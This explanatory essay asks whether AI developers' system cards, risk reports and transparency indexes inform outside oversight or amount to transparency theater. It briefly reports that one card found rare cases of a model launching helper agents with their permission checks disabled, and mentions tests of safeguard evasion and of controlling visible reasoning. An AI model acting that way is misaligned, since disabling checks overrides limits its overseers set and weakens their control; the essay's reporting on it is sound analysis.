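# Whether AI developers' disclosures inform oversight or serve as transparency theater

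## What AI developers publish and what is in dispute

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about what a model can do, how they tested it for danger, and why they judged it fit for release. These documents are a form of disclosure, which is information about an AI system or its developer's practices that the developer releases, either by choice or because a law requires it. Oversight is the ability of people outside the developer to find out what it does, judge it, and make it change course. People disagree about how much oversight the disclosures support. Some see them as information that regulators, researchers, journalists and watchdog groups can use. Others call much of it transparency theater, meaning disclosure that looks like openness but leaves outsiders no better able to judge or correct the developer.

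### One system card

The American AI company Anthropic published a 212-page *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Both names refer to the same language model. Fable is the version for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards in some fields and is for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. The longest part of the card, at 49 pages, assesses the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer and users intend. Another 40 pages report scores on tests of abilities such as coding, 31 cover tests for catastrophic risk, and 27 cover the welfare of the model itself. Most of the rest covers cybersecurity, harmful requests and the model's safety when it acts as an agent, and one paragraph describes the training data.

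Anthropic wrote the card and ran most of the tests. METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested the model's ability to do AI research, and the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics provided an RNA design challenge on which it had already scored 57 people. One subsection is Claude's review of the alignment assessment.

All this is meant to justify a release. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds of danger, and the card contains the company's finding on each. The lower of the two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is serious help with known weapons. Anthropic already treats its recent models as past it and relies on safeguards to keep that risk low. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. To test Fable 5.1 against CB-2, Anthropic had experts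 plan catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and rate that help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight on the level of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave it a 4. Two chemists found the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded from this and several other tests, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of CB-2, and released it with the biological safeguards it had used on the previous model.

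OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, structures its system cards similarly. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) has chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, followed by chapters on safeguards and the threats they should stop. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats three new models as highly capable in two dangerous fields and states that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". A modern system card thus has to make claims about both how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are good enough.

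### Where the documents came from

The oldest of these documents is the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) as a short structured document that gives a trained model's intended uses, test results and limits. They wanted the results split by group, so that a buyer could see whether, for instance, a program that detects smiles works equally well on older and younger faces. In 2022 Meta published a "system card" on how Instagram ranks posts, and OpenAI published one for its image generator DALL·E 2. The term changed from "model" to "system" because the harm a model does depends partly on the filters, access rules and products around it. The system card has since become the longer report that a developer publishes with a major model, covering safety tests, safeguards and the case for release. In September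 2023 Anthropic introduced the safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI followed that December, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own. People want to know whether companies keep these promises, so developers also publish framework reports, which describe how they applied their frameworks to a particular model or over a particular period.

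Anthropic calls its framework reports "risk reports". A risk report covers all of the company's models at a given date, while a system card covers what one new model changes. The August 2026 report describes the position as of July 15, so a reader who wants the whole argument for releasing Fable 5.1 nearly seven weeks later needs both documents. People outside the companies use the terms more loosely. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the September system card a "200+ page model card", although model cards were originally meant to be short.

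For most of this history, developers published by choice. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models also require documentation, but much of the detail goes to regulators and not to the public. Anthropic maintains one compliance framework for both regimes. Much is still voluntary under both, including 2019-style model cards and most of the material in a system card, such as 40 pages of ability scores or 27 pages on model welfare.

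### Two positions

Defenders of disclosure argue that a document can help others oversee a developer, though it can't do so by itself. It makes facts available to people who can act on them and creates a dated record of the developer's statements, so that someone can hold the company to them later. On this view, it matters little that hardly anyone reads a card from end to end, because one reader who finds the right page may be enough.

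Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a 319-page document published on June 9, 2026, disclosed that Anthropic had begun to limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. A reader, Jonathon Ready, noticed the passage, and the next day the programmer and blogger Simon Willison shared it more widely in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). The title states the objection that people would get worse help without knowing it. On June 11 Anthropic added a note to the card's changelog, explaining that the earlier text had described "the initial version" of these safeguards. The dates alone do not prove that complaints caused the revision, but they show that outsiders found a contested practice within a day of publication, in a document that many people would call unreadable. It is hard to see how they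 would have found it so fast without the card.

The opposing position takes its name from "security theater", a phrase that the security technologist Bruce Schneier popularized in *Beyond Fear* (2003) for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer, such as many of those used in airports after September 11, 2001. Critics applied "transparency theater" to governments and social media companies before applying it to AI developers. In the case of AI, it means disclosures that make people feel informed without informing them, or trust that somebody competent has checked when nobody has.

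Schneier later conceded that security theater is sometimes useful. When people fear a danger far more than it deserves, such as the abduction of babies from hospitals, a measure that mainly reassures them may be worth having. This defense probably does not apply to AI, because judging whether the public's fear of a model is excessive requires good information about the model, which theatrical disclosure does not provide.

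Both camps can find support in the same passage. For the September card, Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. The score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test no longer seemed able to distinguish between strong models. A defender will point out that the company published an unfavorable score along with its reasons for discounting it, so others can challenge those reasons. A critic will answer that the company set the threshold, ran the test and then decided that the test did not count, and that outsiders who disagree cannot change the decision.

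The dispute is about what outsiders can do after publication that they could not do before, whatever the developer intends. A company may sincerely publish a card that leaves outsiders no better placed, in which case the card is theater. A card published grudgingly, under legal compulsion, may still give a regulator the one fact that matters. Evidence about developers' motives therefore does little to settle the dispute.

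### Four charges

Critics bring four charges against current disclosures: selective disclosure, unverifiable claims, information overload, and legitimation without accountability.

The charge of selective disclosure is that developers publish what is favorable or harmless and leave out the rest. In the September card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low" and reported very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with their permission checks disabled, so the simplest version of the charge is false of that card. A more careful version is that readers can judge only what is published and cannot see how much the developer held back. The training data, for example, is "a proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material, and anyone who wants to know more has to ask Anthropic. Companies have respectable reasons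 for some omissions, such as protecting trade secrets or keeping detailed pathogen results from people who could misuse them, but readers are missing the same information whatever the reason.

A claim is unverifiable when people outside the company cannot test it. In the weapons exercises described above, participants generally worked with an earlier snapshot of the model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards, and the public cannot obtain that snapshot to repeat the work. When Anthropic released its next model in November, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major card at length, complained about the judgments the company draws from such tests. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that decisions about risk thresholds are "ultimately a function of vibes": the company gathers data, the numbers go up a little, and it then decides whether they have gone up enough.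 Mowshowitz thinks that most of these decisions come out right and disputes only one in the November card, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear which higher number would have changed its decision. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, studies verifiability by comparing cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as documents, without trying to evaluate the models.

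One charge against these disclosures is information overload. Flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a hostile blog post, calls the 319-page June card "bloated". A friendlier review of OpenAI's November card, Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), mentions skipping the many parts that look just as one would expect and that "need to be in the system card in case something goes wrong". That is a reason for long cards, since a dull page may become important after an accident, but it also implies that such pages are not there for today's reader. Disclosures also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, so the 212-page September card described the company's newest flagship for just ten weeks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists three addenda to earlier cards among its recent updates.

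The cards are hard to compare, which makes their length more of a burden. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, found this when they tried to condense the evidence on several new models into something like trading cards. Developers often test different things, and when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions or settings. They also organize their cards differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's September card, has a chapter of about 28 pages on monitorability, which is how well an overseer can follow what a model is doing and thinking. Anthropic put its tests of whether the model can evade safeguards, including how far it can control its visible reasoning, in eight pages of the alignment assessment.

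The charge of legitimation without accountability is that publishing makes a developer look responsible, and may win it public trust or lighter regulation, without giving anyone outside the power to hold it accountable. When OpenAI writes that safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk, OpenAI has decided what is sufficient. Even a complete, accurate and readable card would leave that decision with OpenAI. This charge therefore differs from the complaints about omission, proof and length, which a developer could in principle meet by writing a better document. Accountability has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator, a court or a customer willing to stop using the product.

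The remedies also conflict. A developer that publishes everything to avoid omissions makes the overload worse, while one that responds to complaints about length with a ten-page summary has to choose what to include. Judging a disclosure therefore requires several separate tests.

Those tests apply to any disclosure, whether a system card or a report required by statute. The first step is to identify who the disclosure is for and what it should change, because it can work only through a chain of reactions by readers and the developer, which scholars call the action cycle. The next is to check what the developer has left out, whether the reported results support the safety claim, whether outsiders have checked it, and whether the intended readers can understand it. The third is to trace whether and how the disclosure is used by regulators, prosecutors, public buyers, journalists, researchers,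 and the watchdog groups that read on other people's behalf. The remaining questions are whether a false statement or broken commitment has consequences, what the disclosure does when few people read it, and whether it replaces stronger oversight.

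## Naming who a disclosure is for and what it should change

Governments required companies to publish facts about themselves long before language models existed, and scholars have studied the results closely enough to have a theory of when this works. The best-known version comes from Fung, Graham and Weil, who compared eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007), on subjects including company accounts, nutrition labels, factory pollution and school performance. They began as skeptics and ended, by their own account, as pragmatists, because some of the policies had been expensive failures and others had clearly worked.

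They called their subject targeted transparency, meaning a policy that requires particular organizations to disclose specified facts in order to change a specified behavior. A freedom-of-information law, by contrast, opens government records in general, for any use.

### From publication to response

A disclosure policy needs a purpose, a list of who must disclose, a scope, a format and a means of enforcement. A 1986 American law on toxic pollution shows why each matters. Its purpose was to reduce toxic releases. It applied to manufacturers but at first exempted power plants and mines, which also release large amounts. Its scope was a list of chemicals, and many companies had to add up their releases of these for the first time. The format was pounds of each chemical per factory per year, regardless of toxicity, and journalists then named the "worst" polluters by weight. The law set a penalty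 of $25,000 per violation, but nobody systematically audited the figures, and some reported reductions came from changes in how companies estimated their releases.

Fung and colleagues found that disclosure policies nearly always define who must disclose but seldom define who should use the information. Most laws specify only "the public". This lets new groups use the information in ways legislators did not foresee, but it also means that nobody has to design the disclosure for a particular person with a particular choice to make.

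Fung and colleagues described what has to happen after publication as a loop called the action cycle. Users notice the information, understand it, and change their view of the product or organization. They then change what they do, perhaps by buying something else, selling shares or organizing a protest. The discloser has to notice these actions, work out what caused them, and decide that a response is worth the cost. Finally, it has to change its own conduct in a way that serves the policy's purpose.

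Fung and colleagues distinguish between a disclosure policy that has effects and one that is effective, meaning that its effects serve the policy's purpose. Suppose shoppers read the label on a packet of cookies and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat. The label has had an effect, and manufacturers may well respond, but nobody's risk of heart disease has gone down.

The cycle often breaks early because people make most of their choices by habit and do not look for more information. The main finding of *Full Disclosure* is that information works when it is "embedded" in decisions people already make. For that to happen, users must find the information valuable, have it when and where they choose, and understand it. Similar conditions apply to the discloser. For example, a food company that sees sales of a sugary cereal fall may blame a rival's advertising and leave the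 recipe unchanged.

Fung and colleagues had enough research to grade eight of their eighteen policies. They rated three as highly effective: companies' financial reports, banks' reports on whom they lend to, and the hygiene grades in the windows of Los Angeles restaurants. They rated nutrition labels, pollution reports and data sheets on workplace chemicals as moderately effective, and the other two policies as failures. One is a law that makes large employers give sixty days' notice before they close a plant, when the company has already decided. The other is the publication of death rates after heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. In a Pennsylvania survey, 87 percent of cardiologists reported that the figures had little or no influence on their referrals, while more than half of the surgeons had become less willing to operate on the sickest patients.

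These grades fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence for it than they look. The same authors judged both how well each policy was embedded and how well it had worked, and they chose the eight policies because other researchers had already studied them.

Mortgage lending is probably the most useful of the eight for AI. Since 1975 American banks have had to publish data on their home loans, which now include the borrower's race, sex and income. Few borrowers look at these figures when they choose a lender, but community groups did. They acted as intermediaries, people who read disclosures and turn them into complaints, ratings or advice for others. They could complain when a bank wanted to merge with another, because it needed approval from regulators, who check whether a bank has met the credit needs of the communities it serves. Banks tended to improve their lending before they applied.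 A dense technical dataset that was no use to most customers could still work, because the people who read it could make trouble for a bank when it needed approval.

### What happened to the restaurant grades

The Los Angeles restaurant grades are the theory's leading example. In January 1998 the county began grading restaurants A, B or C based on their inspections, and most of its large cities soon required restaurants to post the grade. Diners can see it at the door, understand it immediately and go elsewhere. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that after grading began, inspection scores rose, customers responded to the grades, and hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20 percent.

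To obtain the illness figure, they compared changes. In 1998 foodborne hospitalizations fell by 13.3 percent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 percent in the rest of California. Los Angeles hospitals might simply have admitted fewer patients of every kind that year, so Jin and Leslie added a second comparison, with digestive disorders that have nothing to do with food hygiene, such as ulcers. The logic of the design is:

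effect of grades = (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere, for foodborne illness) − (change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere, for other digestive disorders)

When one kind of illness falls in one place just after restaurant grades are introduced, the grades seem likely to be the cause. The finding became famous, and nearly thirty jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, went on to adopt restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited it in 61 percent of the debates that preceded such decisions.

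While planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding county, Ho and his coauthors noticed that foodborne hospitalizations vary so erratically that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect. To find out why the original study had been able to detect one in Los Angeles, they gathered hospital records from 1983 to 2009, rather than the five years that study had used, and added the cases of foodborne illness that doctors and laboratories must report to the state.

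The longer record includes one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit Southern California hardest in 1994 and 1995. It apparently came from contaminated eggs, mainly from one large ranch. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, so they covered the recovery but not the surge before it. Egg producers adopted strict safety programs, and cases dropped across the region whether or not a county had introduced grades. In 1998, reported salmonella fell by 41 percent in Orange County, which had no grades, and by 20 percent in Los Angeles.

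Ho and colleagues checked the original analysis by rerunning it as if the other counties of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998. They found the same "effect" in those counties, even though they had changed nothing.

They also found a flaw in the statistics. After grading began, foodborne hospitalizations fell by about 17 percent in both Los Angeles and the rest of Southern California, while hospitalizations for other digestive disorders rose by 8 or 9 percent in both places. The grades therefore had no apparent effect in this comparison. But the original model allowed the comparison region only one trend for both kinds of illness, so it blended a large fall and a smaller rise into a fall of about 5 percent. This made Los Angeles seem to have done much better than its neighbors and produced a spurious effect of roughly 24 percent. With the whole of California as the comparison,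 the corrected model still shows a fall of 14 to 18 percent. That fall shrinks to about 10 percent, too little to distinguish from chance, once the data include campylobacter, a leading cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, maintained that foodborne hospitalizations in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They agreed that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding two more years of data from before the grades removes the effect, and that such spillovers would also undermine the original study's design. Anyone proposing spillovers also has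 to explain why salmonella fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles County, which had the grades.

The grades may still have improved health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledged that sounder designs lack the statistical power to detect even substantial effects. Their best estimate of mandatory grading's effect, compared with the rest of Southern California, is zero, plus or minus about a fifth. They did not reexamine the other two findings, on inspection scores and on customers, and later work supports the one on customers. *Digitizing Disclosure* (2018), based on a project with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. An explicit alert about the worst offenders cut purchase intentions by a further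 9 percent, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to earn another.

The evidence therefore supports the early part of the action cycle fairly well. People use a simple fact if they see it while they are choosing, and businesses seem to respond. Nobody has established that fewer people fall ill as a result, which is the end of the cycle. Even the better inspection scores may make restaurants look slightly better than they are, since the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung and colleagues founded, mentions some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. On the same page, the project still reports that hospitalizations fell by 13 to 20 percent. By the standard of *Full Disclosure*, the grades have had effects, but it is unknown whether they are effective.

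Los Angeles had about 213 hospitalizations for salmonella a year, too few to settle whether a disclosure policy had reduced them. For an AI catastrophe that has never happened, there are no cases to count. Anyone evaluating a safety disclosure will therefore have to look for a change in the developer's conduct, such as a stronger safeguard or a delayed release, and should decide beforehand which change would count.

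### Three gaps in the laws on training data

Ho and other Stanford researchers bring this line of research to AI in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They examine laws that make developers disclose their training data, which is the text, images and other material from which a model learns. They find three fallacies in how legislators think about these laws, each of which hides a gap.

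The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's goal and the information it requires companies to disclose. Where this gap exists, the disclosures could not achieve the goal even if every company complied perfectly.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what disclosure rules require and what anyone makes companies do. Shen and colleagues consider the nutrition label, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite, a poor example to follow. When the US Food and Drug Administration took random samples in 1994, it found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Disclosures about training data are even harder to check, because a laboratory can test food, but nobody can reliably work out from a finished model what its developer trained it on.

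The impact gap remains even when the information is accurate and sufficient. To close it, readers have to understand the information, which is difficult when documents are long. They also need an alternative. If every model that writes good news copy has learned from copyrighted journalism, a customer who objects has no other model to choose. And the pressure has to push companies in the right direction. After American law made sesame an allergen that labels must declare, more foods began to list it, because declaring too much is less risky for a company than declaring too little.

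California's AB 2013, passed in 2024 and in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Supporters hoped it would ease problems with copyright, privacy, bias and false output, and help people choose between products.

A novelist who suspects that a company has trained a model on her book needs to know whether the book is in the data before she decides whether to hire a lawyer or ask for a license fee. According to Shen and colleagues, the least disclosure that would serve her is "membership access", where she submits a text and the developer answers yes or no. AB 2013 instead requires developers to say whether their datasets include any copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data. Copyright begins when someone creates a work, so the training data for a model built on large amounts of recent web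 text almost certainly includes copyrighted material, which the novelist could have guessed without the disclosure.

The companies' posted statements support this. Google has one brief statement for all its generative AI services, in which it admits that the datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data. Anthropic tries to cover every item in the statute, and its document is the most detailed of the three, but she could not learn about her book from it either.

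The European Union's AI Act has stronger enforcement than AB 2013. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a data summary on a standard template. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine them up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency, so the state's attorney general would probably have to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But the novelist gains little from Europe's larger fines, since neither law gives her a way to look up her book.

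AB 2013 became vaguer as legislators amended it. The bill originally required "a description" of the datasets. Industry groups objected that this was hard to do and would expose trade secrets, so legislators reduced the requirement to a high-level summary, accepted general ranges in place of exact counts, and added exemptions. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, still sued in 2025 to block the law. It argued, among other things, that the law forced it to surrender trade secrets and that nobody had made clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues, who want more useful disclosure, agree with xAI on that last point.

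Membership access would not solve the novelist's problem by itself. A developer could answer falsely, and checking the answer requires access to the data. It is also unclear what counts as being "in the data", since a search for exact phrases will miss a translation or a paraphrase. If the courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, she will have no remedy even if she learns that her book was used. Developers also have little incentive to answer honestly, because an honest answer gives evidence to people who may sue them for infringement, and the $2,500 penalty for saying too little is small next to that risk.

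The same summary can still serve other purposes. Shen and colleagues think this kind of documentation is enough for someone who wants to know whether a developer used any personal data or how it cleaned its data. Any judgment of AB 2013 therefore depends on which of its purposes one considers, and its supporters had at least five.

### How a chain of decent links delivers little

Each of these conditions may look achievable on its own, but a disclosure must meet all of them, and the losses multiply. The following table illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers. It starts with 100 facts about a model that matter for safety and shows how many are left after each step. In the first column of figures, 70 percent of the remaining facts get through each step. In the second, the developer discloses everything and the other steps stay at 70 percent. In the last, the developer again discloses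 everything, but only one checkable fact in ten reaches a reader with any power.

| Step | 70 percent at every step | Full disclosure | Full disclosure, few powerful readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer discloses the fact | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Outsiders can check it | 49 | 70 | 70 |
| Someone with power reads it | 34 | 49 | 7 |
| That reader acts on it | 24 | 34 | 5 |
| The developer changes its conduct | 17 | 24 | 3 |

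Although 70 percent is a respectable rate for any single step, 83 of the 100 facts have no effect. Full disclosure raises the number that do have an effect only from 17 to 24. If only one fact in ten reaches a powerful reader, that number is just 3 even with full disclosure, and finding more such readers is the quickest way to raise it. Doubling the share of facts that reach one to two in ten would raise the number to about 7, whereas making every fact checkable would raise it only to about 5.

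In reality the steps affect one another. A developer is probably least willing to disclose the facts that matter most, which makes the outcome worse than the table shows. But readers with power look for important facts rather than picking them at random, and a single fact may be enough to stop a release. Developers may also fix a problem before anyone reads about it. As soon as the pollution law required them to report, executives at some major companies announced cuts of up to 90 percent. So the table cannot be used to estimate how much a real disclosure achieves, but it does give a reason to look for the weakest step before demanding a longer document.

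### Which reader, which decision, which change

Anyone judging a disclosure, or a bill that would require one, should first write down who is supposed to read the disclosure, what decision that reader faces, and what the developer should do differently as a result.

The reader, the decision and the change all have to be specific. Naming "the public" as the reader or "accountability" as the change is too vague. For AB 2013 and copyright, the reader is a novelist, the decision is whether to seek payment, and the change is that the developer licenses her book or stops using it. Once this is written down, someone who knows nothing about machine learning can see that a high-level summary won't be enough for the novelist.

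The audience for a system card is harder to name, because its possible readers need different things. If a card reports that a model falls below a threshold for biological weapons, a biologist who wants to challenge the finding needs to know how the developer ran the test. A company deciding whether to buy access may need only the conclusion and the name of whoever checked it. An official who could demand stronger safeguards needs to know what would happen if the finding were wrong. A card that gives the conclusion but omits the method might satisfy the company and be useless to the biologist.

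The answers should also include a date. Developers usually publish a system card with the model, which is too late to influence the decision to release it. The card can therefore inform only decisions that are still open, such as whether to buy the model, whether to restrict it, or what to demand before the next release. Mortgage data had force because banks needed a regulator's approval to merge. Anyone who defends an AI disclosure should be able to name the decision that gives it similar force.

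## Finding what has been left out

A reader who knows which decision a disclosure should inform can then look for missing facts that bear on that decision. These are hard to notice because a model card that omits a failed test looks just like one for a model that never failed. A reader can find omissions by comparing the document with a fixed checklist, with the same developer's earlier documents and promises, or with what journalists, courts and outside testers later reveal.

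### A checklist of one hundred questions

The best-known checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford and other American universities began in October 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about each company's flagship model. In the latest edition, 34 of them cover what went into the model, such as data, labor and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company earns one point for each indicator where it discloses enough detail.

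For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 companies to report on all 100 of its indicators. Seven agreed. The researchers added six companies that they considered too important to leave out, and compiled reports on these from public documents, partly with an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed 89.4 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then contest its scores or supply more information. This process raised the average score by almost 10 points.

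The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down). The table shows the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, with any earlier scores.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
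| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |

IBM earned all 34 points for what went into its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it, since the market neither forces companies to disclose nor prevents them. That is probably right for many of the indicators, but IBM also has less to lose by disclosing. It says its model cost $10 million to build, and the recipe for such a model is worth much less to a rival than one for a frontier model.

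The total score is a poor guide to safety because an indicator on water use counts as much as one on testing for risks before release. The individual indicators are more useful. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Selective disclosure would produce this pattern, since high ability scores help sell a model and a bad risk result may help someone sue. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers could not tell how much of a high score came from memory.

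### Why the average fell in 2025

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by members of the index team, leads with the fall from 58 to 40 but notes that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted and only nine were unchanged. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

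The companies also changed. Five that averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four that averaged about 22 joined. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell only from 55 to 49, so most of the 17-point drop comes from the change in companies. Of those nine, IBM and Writer rose sharply, while the other seven lost about 15 points on average. It is impossible to say how much of that loss comes from the stricter questions.

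Mistral's score fell the most, from 55 to 18, but the comparison is unfair because in 2024 it reported on a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone could download, while in 2025 its flagship was a closed model and it submitted no report. Companies that prepared their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, and those that left the work to the researchers averaged 25. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 is harder to discount, because Meta prepared its own report both times. It had published a long technical report on Llama 2, the model in the 2024 edition, but none on Llama 4.

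The best evidence of a real decline comes from cases where a developer stopped answering a question that hadn't changed. AI21 Labs disclosed that it trained its earlier model on 1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, but gave no figure for the next one. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power for GPT-4 but named no provider for its later model o3. These are small facts, but changes to the questionnaire can't explain why they are missing.

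The project home page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the December 2025 edition as the latest, and there seems to be no 2026 edition yet. The scores therefore cover models such as o3, Claude 4 and Grok 3, and predate SB 53. A reader can still use the index's questions to check a new system card, but the company's old score may not apply to it.

### What companies disclosed when somebody asked

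The 2024 edition is more informative about why facts are missing. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the 100 indicators from 2023 but asked companies to report on themselves, where the first edition had relied on a search for public information. Fourteen of the 19 developers they approached did so. On average, each released information on 16.6 indicators that it had never made public, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Without these disclosures the average would have been about 44, so asking companies to report probably produced most of the rise from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024.

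AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2, and the startup Writer disclosed that training its model had emitted 207 tons of carbon dioxide. The companies evidently had this information, or could get it within weeks, and had no overriding reason to keep it secret. Companies may leave much out of their disclosures only because nobody has asked for it.

Some of the new disclosures added little. Several companies only clarified that they did not use outside workers to prepare training data, and OpenAI's only addition was about an already withdrawn tool for detecting machine-written text. The method also depends on companies' willingness to take part. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025. One company that declined in 2025 said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself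 as an AI developer.

Anyone judging a disclosure can use the same method on a small scale by sending the developer the questions it has not answered. Public buyers, who receive information on vendors' FactSheets, are well placed to do this because they can wait for an answer before signing. If the developer refuses, the buyer at least knows that the developer chose not to answer.

### Late and missing cards

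Readers can also check a disclosure against the developer's promises. The largest possible omission is the entire model card, and three major developers released models without one in 2025.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, pointed out that without a model card nobody outside Google could know whether it had run any safety evaluations. According to Fortune (2025), Google said on April 2 that it had done the testing and that a card would follow. It published a six-page card on April 16. When an expert called the card "meager", Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Google explained that it writes a full technical report only once per model family. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, adds that it does so only for models it regards as past the experimental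 stage. A longer report followed in late June.

In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul summit promises. The two sides disagree about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview, but the public could use it, and people could misuse it as easily as a finished product. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point at which a model becomes publicly accessible, a definition that would cover the March preview.

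Comparing two versions of the card also shows what Google removed. The original April 16 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) opens with a promise of separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations, "including one coming soon". The opening of the May 9 version replaces that sentence with a note that Google may update its cards from time to time. Google did publish such reports later, including the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, so the edit does not prove that it had abandoned the plan. But someone who read only the May card would not have known that a report was due "soon".

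OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and announced that it would not publish a safety report on it. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 is "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini, two of its other models, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI at least refused openly, so outsiders can dispute its reason. The reason is weak, though, because a model can be dangerous without being its developer's best. It also lets the developer decide which of its models need a report.

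xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date August 20, about six weeks later. xAI is not known to have explained the gap.

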